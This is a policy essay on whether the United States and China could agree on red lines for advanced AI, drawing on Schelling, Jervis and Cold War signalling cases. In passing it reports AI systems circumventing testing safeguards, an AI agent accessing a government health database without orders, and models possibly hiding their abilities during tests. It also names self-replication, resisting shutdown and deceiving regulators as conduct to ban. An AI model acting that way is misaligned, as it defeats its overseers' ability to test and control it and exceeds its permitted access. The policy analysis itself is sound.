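Rivals without an agreement have to arrive at the same line independently. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails. They would win only if a partner they could not talk to gave the same answer. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. People chose heads, though it was no better than tails, because they expected their partners to choose it and to expect the same of them. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*.

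A limit on weapons can also be a focal point. Schelling observed that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is simple. Each side can guess that the other has "none" in mind, and a single confirmed use is a violation. Once a state makes one exception, there is no obvious place to stop. Germany exploited such an exception at Ypres by releasing gas from canisters instead of projectiles.

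Other limits can be focal too, such as a river, a round number or the status quo. These are weaker when the two sides measure differently. "No further than today" is a simple rule for a border, but for AI each side would first have to know how far the other's AI had advanced.

President Barack Obama's red line on Syria shows what can go wrong. In August 2012, he said the United States would consider a red line crossed if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moved or used in Syria's civil war. A norm already existed against any use of chemical weapons, but Obama's wording left room for some use. In June 2013, the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used them on a small scale several times in the past year, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more support to the opposition. That August, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed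 more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. Obama prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval. He called off the effort when Syria accepted a Russian-backed plan to surrender its chemical arsenal.

Obama's red line on chemical weapons in Syria was hard to evade, since the government couldn't gas a city without crossing it. Violations were harder to observe, and American intelligence took months to confirm the small attacks. The line was also unclear, because nobody knew how much was "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. But that vagueness can't explain the American response to the Ghouta attack, which crossed the line on any reading. Even a precise line would have depended on Obama's willingness to enforce it.

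The threat did help persuade Syria to give up about 1,300 metric tons of declared chemicals, although Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In September 2013 Obama said that the world, not he, had set the red line. That confused a norm that most countries shared with a threat that only the United States had made.

### The lines scientists have proposed

In March 2024, 24 Chinese and Western experts signed a list of AI red lines in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *AI Safety in China #13*, they included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

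- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence.
- None should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm.
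- None should "consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misjudge whether it could or would cross the other lines.

By Schelling's standard, the line on copying and self-improvement is the strongest, because it allows exceptions only with human approval. The reference to the weapons conventions is similarly firm. Elsewhere the lines depend on words of degree, which two hostile governments would probably interpret differently.

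At a later meeting in Venice, the group added that developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such red lines (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). That would help a government supervise its own companies, but a foreign rival would learn little unless the government shared the results.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, organized by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a nonprofit. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organizers gave examples but did not endorse any particular line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as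 replicating themselves or resisting shutdown.

The organizers define a red line as an internationally agreed prohibition, which is closer to a legal ban than to a deterrent threat. A government that accepted one would still have to decide what to do if a rival broke it.

### Have governments adopted any of them?

No government has adopted either list as a whole. The closest match to a single item is the joint political pledge by the United States and China in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. UNESCO's 193 member states have also endorsed a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but this has little to do with a race for more powerful AI.

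The idea of red lines on AI gained support in September 2026. On September 7, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, a group of national leaders issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-one countries backed the appeal at first, not including the United States or China (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). Within days, more than 27 leaders had signed.

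The US government was unreceptive. On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI drift toward global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

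These objections did not rule out talks with Beijing. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The official passages about the new dialogue and incident channel quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not specify a threshold at which either government would respond.

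*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies pledged in Paris in November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents. A pledge to test is useful, but it does not specify which results would be unacceptable. On November 24, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

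### How the candidate lines fare

None of the main candidates passes all three tests.

| Candidate line | Must a rival cross it to cause the feared outcome? | Can others observe a crossing? | Is it clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a set figure | Less so each year | Partly | Yes |
| A dangerous capability | Yes, for that danger | Poorly | Only with an agreed test |
| Intelligence recursion | Probably, for a sudden leap | Poorly | Only at the extreme |
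| AI deciding on a nuclear launch | No | Hardly at all | Yes |
| An AI attack on infrastructure | Yes, but the harm has then begun | The damage, but often not who caused it | Partly |

**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is easy to express as a number, and large training runs leave some physical evidence because they need many chips and a lot of power. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

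Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, which weakens a red line based on training compute. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, that the red line is set at that level, and that better algorithms halve the operations needed every year. After four years, a rival could build the same model with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the line. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, through further training or by giving it better tools.

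The Centre for Future Generations would raise its threshold once models of that size proved safe, so that regulators could focus on unfamiliar systems. A movable threshold makes sense for a domestic rule, but it is less convincing as a warning to a rival, who may hope to move it again.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A rival would find this line harder to evade, and satellites and trade records could help reveal violations. But states would have to delay or give up some of AI's benefits, which is a lot to ask of a government that does not yet believe in the danger.

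**Dangerous capabilities.** A line on what a model can do addresses the danger more directly. For example, AI can't help terrorists make a biological weapon until a model is capable of giving that help. But MIRI points out that AI tends to improve across many skills at once and that developers have trouble predicting how good their next model will be at a given task. A foreign government would know even less because it would have to rely on spies.

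Testing could make the line clearer. *Uplift studies* compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Participants at a December 2025 meeting of 76 experts in London proposed using such studies to measure manipulation, according to The Future Society's summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The same method could apply to weapons. Governments would still have to agree on how much extra ability is too much, and a model might hide its ability during the test.

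States may find it easier to agree on a limit of "none" for uses of AI than for capabilities. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). States in the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced these weapons, so they would not need a new limit. But a secret weapons program that used AI would be as hard to detect as one that did not.

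**Nuclear launch decisions.** "No AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" is the clearest candidate, and a state gives up little by accepting it. However, outsiders can hardly check what happens inside a nuclear command center. The London participants noted that a person might simply approve whatever the machine recommended, which they called rubber-stamping. AI could also contribute to a launch while every state kept to the line, for instance if a system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a president with five minutes to decide believed it.

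**Attacks on infrastructure.** An AI-enabled attack on power or water supplies could do great harm, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* lists cyber escalation first among the dangers that worry policymakers across political systems. It may be hard to tell what caused a blackout. A red line drawn at the attack itself also gives no early warning, so it works only if the attacker fears the consequences.

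An AI agent may cross a red line without anyone having ordered it to. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on September 23, 2026, that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A government that drew its red line at attacks would have to decide whether an unordered intrusion counted as one. Counting accidents could let a programming mistake start a crisis, but excluding them would let an attacker claim that its agent acted without orders.

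### When does AI research become automatic?

Many strategists regard intelligence recursion as the most important red line. Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, has described this line as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call intelligence recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance and also a plausible way to lose control.

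That line is easy to picture, but companies are approaching it gradually. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models.

Other measures from the same period give quite different impressions. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. A Chinese official could cite the 90 percent to raise the alarm or the 26 to avoid a confrontation.

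Suppose Beijing based its red line on the share of research that AI leads. Twenty-six percent would be too early to declare a recursion, because people would still lead most of the work and supervise the rest. One hundred percent would match the definition but might come too late. It might also never be officially reached, because a company could keep a few people to approve the AI's decisions. Fifty percent might be easy to agree on because it is a round number, but no particular change happens at that level.

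In a simple model, AI does a share *f* of research work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, so research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is about 1.4 times the original speed at 26 percent, twice at 50 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. This suggests that the danger lies at the higher shares. A red line at 50 percent would prohibit a fairly modest speed-up, and one at 99 percent would leave very little room for error.

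On November 5, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. In the simple model, doubling the speed would require AI to do half the work, not 26 percent. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Claude also helps with research that people lead. A rival that tracked only the 26 percent figure would have missed some of the acceleration.

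The gradual rise makes it hard to choose a moment to respond. Between February and August, Claude's share grew by a little over four percentage points a month. At that rate, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027, but that month would look much like the one before, and few leaders would risk a war over four percentage points. Beijing's estimates would also be imprecise. If they could be off by ten points either way, Beijing could not be sure the true share had passed 50 percent until its estimate reached 60, which would take more than two extra months.

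Even evaluators with privileged access get incomplete information. Anthropic gave METR internal data, but the published assessment leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers go faster. A foreign government would normally see only the redacted version, unless it had a source inside the company.

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. Anthropic said its decision reflected its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. It makes sense for a company to take precautions early. But if a rival government also treated an expected speed-up as crossing a red line, it could use a forecast to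 justify an attack, and the other side could not show that it had kept to the line.

In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That gives foreign governments a date to watch, but OpenAI will decide whether it has met the goal. A government might act too late if it waits for OpenAI's announcement, or feel pressure to act before March 2028 if it takes the date seriously.

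How late a rival can notice a recursion and still respond depends on how fast the recursion would go. David Abecassis, a critic of the sabotage proposal, has argued that it could take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, superintelligence comes months to years after a recursion starts. A rival that needed three months to notice would have nine months left to respond if the recursion took a year, but would find out after it was over if it took two weeks. MIRI thinks the red line could not be set any later.

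Looking for a sharper version, the London participants discussed a ban on AI systems updating their own internal parameters in real time. This is close to "none", but a company could avoid it by having AI build a separate successor model. The Beijing line against self-improvement without human approval also covers successors, but people could rubber-stamp the approvals.

The *Statement on RSI 2026* proposes that governments turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold with independent verification. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself.) The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, as the London participants said of any limit on a continuous process. START's limit of 6,000 warheads was also somewhat arbitrary, but it worked because both sides had agreed how to count. Until governments have such an agreement on AI, a limit that one of them sets alone has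 much less force.

### Does a red line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be precise to deter. In their view, deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk, which states can do through precise lines, deliberate ambiguity or continuing communication. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without defining "sufficiently", and that no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day, while tax law, which is unusually precise, is notoriously easy to exploit.

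They accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They propose starting with an ambiguous line and clarifying it through detailed talks about how each state would respond to specific developments. If that failed, a mild act of sabotage could show the rival that it had gone too far.

MIRI answers that an unclear line makes salami slicing easier. The power grid example partly supports this. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. The threat of retaliation may have prevented a blackout, or China may have had no reason to cause one, but the threat did not prevent the preparations.

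The comparison with law is also imperfect. In court, a judge decides what is reasonable, and both parties have to accept the decision. Washington and Beijing have no such judge, so each would interpret an ambiguous line to suit itself.

Still, ambiguity can discourage small steps when a rival responds quickly. Suppose Washington will respond once AI leads a certain share of a Chinese company's research, and Beijing thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70 percent. Raising the share from 30 to 34 percent carries a 10 percent chance of crossing the line. If nothing happens, the next four points carry an 11 percent chance, and the risk keeps growing, to 50 percent for the step from 62 to 66. If Washington had announced a line at 70 percent, none of those steps would have risked crossing it.

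This works only if Beijing can trust that silence means it has not crossed the line. Suppose the line is at 50 percent, Washington needs three months to notice a crossing, and the share rises by four points a month. China would be at 62 percent by the time Washington reacted. Beijing would have taken three months of silence as permission, and would see the response as an unprovoked attack. Vague lines are therefore most dangerous for activities that outsiders find hard to observe, such as automated research inside a company.

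A state can be precise about what it forbids and vague about how it will respond. That is roughly American policy on Taiwan, and it gives a rival less room to misjudge the line. For AI, a state would have to draw the line at something crude but visible, such as very large concentrations of chips, and accept that it would also catch some harmless projects. Recursion has no such natural marker, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would need to keep talking about it. American officials could use the new US–China dialogue to discuss particular cases, for example by asking how Beijing would react if a company let AI systems design and start training runs overnight with nobody on duty.

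## Learning a rival's intentions from private talks, leaks and intelligence

A Chinese official who answered such a question might be telling the truth, bluffing or reciting a line Beijing had prepared. American officials would have to compare the answer with whatever else they knew about what China wants from AI and what it fears.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided this kind of evidence into signals and indices. A *signal* is something a government says or does to send a message, such as a diplomatic note. An *index* is evidence that observers trust because it seems hard to fake. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), explains that faking an index would require too great a sacrifice or conflict with the actor's basic make-up. Costly signals can serve as indices, but many indices are unintended by-products. If China told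 its provinces to rehearse for an AI system escaping control, foreigners who found out would have an index of Beijing's fear, even though Beijing had sent them no message.

A government that knows what evidence its rival trusts can fake that evidence. In 1944 German intelligence used radio traffic to judge where the Allies meant to land in France, so the Allies broadcast messages from a largely fictitious army group in southeast England. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the real landing in Normandy.

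Whether an observer treats something as an index also depends on their theory of how the rival behaves. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of social unrest. An official who thinks governments start wars to distract their citizens will read unrest abroad as a warning of aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will ignore the unrest.

### Leaks, back channels and disclosures

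States often learn about a rival's intentions through channels less formal than a declaration. These channels differ in who bears the consequences if the information is false.

| Route | How it works | Who pays if the information is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized leak | An official talks to a reporter anonymously, with superiors' approval | Mainly the reporter, unless someone traces the leak to the government |
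| Unauthorized leak | An insider releases information without permission | The leaker and the reporter, since the government never vouched for it |
| Back channel | A leader or trusted aide sends a private message outside normal diplomatic routes | The sender, whose next message the rival will doubt |
| Intelligence disclosure | A government reveals what it has learned about another | The disclosing government, whose later accusations lose credibility |

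Back channels carried lies during the Cold War. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried messages between Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev and Robert Kennedy, passed on assurances that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. The channel lost most of its value once American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there. A false intelligence disclosure can damage a government's credibility for longer. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Some European officials still had that failure in mind in early 2022, when Washington correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine.

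A government may prefer an authorized leak to a public declaration when it isn't sure how a rival will respond. Suppose Washington would cap its largest AI training runs if Beijing did the same. If the president announced this and Beijing refused, the president would look weak. If an anonymous official told a newspaper instead, Washington could test Beijing's reaction and deny the story if the reaction was bad. Beijing could also respond without appearing to give in to a public demand.

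A leaked US offer of mutual restraint is less convincing than a public one because it doesn't commit Washington to anything. A government that only wanted China to slow down could leak the same offer. Beijing might be 40 percent confident that Washington sincerely prefers mutual restraint, and think that 60 percent of sincere governments and 20 percent of insincere ones would announce the offer openly. An announcement would then raise its confidence to about 67 percent. If leaking carries so little risk that 70 percent of sincere governments and 50 percent of insincere ones would try it, a leak would raise Beijing's confidence to only 48 percent. Beijing might also doubt that anyone senior had approved the leak.

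An insider who risks prison to leak a document probably thinks it is genuine and important. But a rival can't infer from that risk whether the government will act on the document.

### Revealing what you know

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations of international rules but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. The same problem arises with intelligence about intentions. If an American spy reported that Chinese leaders were privately afraid of losing control of AI, Washington could use the report to start a frank conversation. But Beijing would wonder who had talked, and Washington might lose the spy.

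Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organization that can receive intelligence in confidence and act on it. They studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary by PoliSciData, they found that members shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Supplying intelligence also gives states some quiet influence over the agency. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that sharing creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control. The United States and China have no such organization for AI.

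Publicizing violations can also weaken the rules being defended. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violations shows other states how common cheating is and makes each violation look more threatening. If Washington publicized every Chinese breach of an informal AI limit, other governments might conclude that nobody was keeping to it. A private complaint would give Beijing a chance to stop and draw less attention to the breach.

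### Gilpatric and the missile gap, 1961

The Kennedy administration revealed what it knew about Soviet missiles while protecting most of its sources. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* recounts that Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that favored Moscow. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, recalled in a WGBH interview that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap actually favored the United States. The intelligence agencies took longer, estimating in June that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational launchers and cutting the figure to between 10 and 25 in September. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* notes that Kennedy received estimates that autumn showing the gap was a myth.

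On October 21 Gilpatric told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*, he added that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable as to force us to accept, at face value," the Kremlin's boasts. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that both the State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech. Gilpatric did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how Washington had counted them.

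Moscow had little reason to take Gilpatric's word for American strength. A memorandum from earlier in Kennedy's presidency, published by the State Department, had recommended publicly avoiding any suggestion of American inferiority "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal." But Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had, so he could conclude from Gilpatric's confidence that Washington knew he had been bluffing. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, later wrote that American officials also briefed allied governments, including some that Soviet spies had penetrated, so that the message would reach Moscow through its own agents.

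The speech was partly about intentions. Khrushchev had been demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said the speech was related to Berlin as well as to talks with NATO allies. If Washington was not afraid of Soviet missiles, it was less likely to give way over the city.

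The effects of Gilpatric's speech are harder to establish. Moscow brought forward a speech by its defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, who told a party congress on October 23 that "the threat does not frighten us," according to Weapons and Warfare. Later that week, American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin. Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for a Berlin settlement on October 17, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't have caused that decision. Some historians think it helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba in 1962, since shorter-range missiles there could make up for his shortage of intercontinental ones. Exposing a rival's weakness to end a bluff can also give the rival a reason to fix it.

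### The Able Archer scare, 1983

In the early 1980s Western governments knew far more about Soviet weapons than about what Soviet leaders feared. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, launched Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Moscow told its officers abroad to look for indicators such as lights on late in ministries and blood drives. Most of these had innocent explanations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, later said that headquarters had asked for alarming reports and his colleagues sent them without believing them.

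From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO ran Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and the KGB sent its foreign stations urgent telegrams about a supposed alert at American bases. Gordievsky, who had been working for British intelligence since 1974, told the British about the telegrams and about RYaN. His reports suggested that some Soviet leaders might seriously expect NATO to attack first, contrary to what many Western officials had assumed.

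This persuaded the British government that NATO needed to avoid accidentally frightening Soviet leaders, and in 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had her officials raise the problem with the US government. The effect on President Ronald Reagan is less certain. On November 18, 1983, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. He made a conciliatory speech in January 1984, before the formal British assessment reached Washington that spring. Gordievsky's reports therefore probably strengthened a change Reagan had already begun.

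Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger." Its report stayed secret until 2015. Nate Jones takes the scare seriously in *Able Archer 83* (2016), while Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in November 1983.

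Moscow had a reason to exaggerate its fears in public, since it wanted to stop the United States from deploying new missiles in West Germany. The secret telegrams are better evidence, because the KGB did not expect the West to read them. But they show only that headquarters wanted its officers to look for an attack. The Politburo may not have believed that one was coming.

The case also shows that sharing a source's information can expose the source. Britain gave Washington the substance of Gordievsky's reports but withheld his name. The CIA worked out who he was anyway, and in 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow, gave his name to the KGB. Gordievsky escaped to Britain that summer.

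### The leaked Nuclear Posture Review, 2002

On March 9, 2002, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Pentagon, in the classified part of its Nuclear Posture Review, had told the military to prepare plans for using nuclear weapons against seven countries: China, Russia, Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria. One scenario in the review was a military confrontation over Taiwan.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was "deeply shocked," and North Korea threatened to reconsider its agreements with the United States. Secretary of State Powell described the document as prudent planning and said that the United States was not about to use nuclear weapons.

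Foreign governments had good reason to believe the leaked document was real, because American officials had written it for one another. It was weaker evidence of what President George W. Bush intended, since armed forces prepare for many wars that their leaders hope to avoid. China and North Korea could not tell from the leak whether the document described a precaution or a plan that Bush wanted to carry out.

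In October 2002 North Korea complained that Washington had made it a target for preemptive nuclear attack, and said this had nullified an earlier joint declaration. The leak gave Pyongyang a justification, but it can't explain the secret uranium enrichment program that American officials confronted North Korea about that month, because the program had begun before the leak. An AI equivalent would be a leaked Pentagon plan for disabling Chinese data centers. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington had considered an attack, but not that it had decided on one.

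### Why a private threat can be believable

Private messages can change what a rival expects, even though a leader who breaks a private promise does not have to face angry voters. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes a case from the fall of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck replied privately and delicately that he could not guarantee German neutrality. Russia believed him and from then on expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

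Trager argues that even a private threat can damage the relationship between two states. A state that feels threatened may build arms, look for new allies or strike first. A government that cares little about the issue will not want to provoke these reactions.

For example, suppose a threat has a 40 percent chance of winning a concession and otherwise leads the rival to arm, which leaves the threatening state worse off by 2. If the concession is worth 5 to a resolved state, that state gains 0.8 on average by making the threat. If the concession is worth only 2 to a less resolved state, that state would lose 0.4 on average, so it keeps quiet. The rival can therefore learn something about the state's resolve from the threat, even though sending it used no resources.

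Trager also shows why a resolved state may say nothing. If the chance of a concession in the example fell to 20 percent, even the resolved state would lose 0.6 by making the threat. It might then stay silent to keep its rival unprepared, and the two could fight a war that a warning would have prevented. Washington should therefore not take Beijing's silence about an American AI project as a sign that Beijing is content with it.

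Other scholars whom Trager discusses give further reasons to take private messages seriously. Anne Sartori argues that states avoid bluffing because they want rivals to believe them next time. Shuhei Kurizaki points out that a state can give in to a private threat without losing face, so a private threat may work where a public one would make the rival resist.

Trager's argument gives much more reason to believe private threats than private promises. If China privately warned that it could not tolerate a particular American project, Washington might respond by guarding the project and tightening chip controls, so China would have a reason not to bluff. A private promise of restraint carries no such risk, because Beijing would want Washington to relax even if the promise were insincere.

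### Evidence from the Berlin crisis

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested which Soviet signals changed American leaders' judgments of Soviet resolve. They collected more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. State Department telegrams (3,977 documents) recorded what Soviet officials said in private, translations by an American monitoring service (10,715) recorded their public statements, and White House papers (3,726) recorded the American leaders' judgments. To measure actions, the researchers searched the *New York Times* and found 91 hostile events, most of which involved military convoys being stopped or detained.

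Katagiri and Min divided the documents into 300-word passages and coded about 1,900 of them by hand for signs that Moscow was willing to use force over Berlin. They used these to train a statistical model, which coded the rest. They then checked whether White House concern rose in the weeks when threats or hostile actions increased.

In an average week, about 2.5 White House documents expressed concern about Soviet resolve. In the paper's April 2018 preprint, a model that controlled for elections, other disputes and the change of president gave the following long-run effects.

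| One additional | Additional White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| Hostile action | 0.29 |
| Private threat by a senior official | 0.13 |
| Public threat by a senior official | 0.07 (could be due to chance) |

The published version also ranks actions first, then private statements, then public ones. Katagiri and Min think public statements rank last because they are noisier. Leaders speak in public to their own citizens, allies and enemies, so their statements point in different directions. In the preprint, the threat scores of senior officials' public statements had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.019 for private ones.

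The study measured threats, so it does not show that private reassurances are more believable than public ones. The number of documents reflects how much attention the White House paid to Soviet resolve, which is not quite the same as how much it believed in that resolve. American diplomats also chose what to report from their private conversations, while the monitoring service recorded a much wider range of public statements, which may explain some of the difference in noise.

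Katagiri and Min describe an example of the multiple-audience problem from October 1973, when the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to deter Moscow from intervening in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled, and some decided that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. The two governments had to resolve the standoff through private messages.

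### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

A message can also fail because its recipient is paying attention to other evidence. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid evidence, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, while intelligence agencies relied more on counts of weapons.

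Both habits can mislead. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain took Adolf Hitler's private assurances as evidence of Hitler's aims. Reagan's personal meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev were more useful, since they helped convince him that Gorbachev's concessions, which required sacrifices, were sincere. But Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, did not change his view of Soviet aims.

British intelligence could not reliably judge German intentions by counting weapons. In April 1938 it estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. American agencies reasoned circularly, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then inferring Soviet intentions from those estimates.

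With AI, the two habits could lead people in the same government to opposite conclusions. American analysts might count China's chips and conclude that it was racing, while a president fresh from a friendly summit might conclude that it was not. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, remembered deferring to the president's reading of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev because only Carter had met him. An adviser on AI might do the same, even with better evidence than the president's impression.

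### The gap between Trump's words and his officials' talks

In September 2026, Beijing had to interpret a clear difference between public and private American positions. On September 24, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence, the White House's new word for AI, "exactly where it is." He said China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Yet Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that American officials had already proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent had met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days earlier. Xinhua disclosed the AI talks in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

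A president can reject global rules and still want a warning if a Chinese AI agent escapes human control. A careful Chinese analyst would treat Trump's post mainly as evidence of what he wanted American voters and companies to hear, and the proposal for incident warnings as evidence that some of his officials feared an incident. The proposal would be weak evidence of restraint, because such warnings would be useful to the United States even if it were developing AI as fast as it could.

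Beijing could check Trump's claim in the post that China wanted to leave things as they were. The claim was wrong, because Xi had called for shared rules on AI in July. Trump may have misunderstood China, or found it useful at home to claim that Beijing agreed with him. American analysts should be equally careful with Xi's statement, made beside Trump, that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg notes that the statement closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that Xi also wanted Washington to loosen its chip controls.

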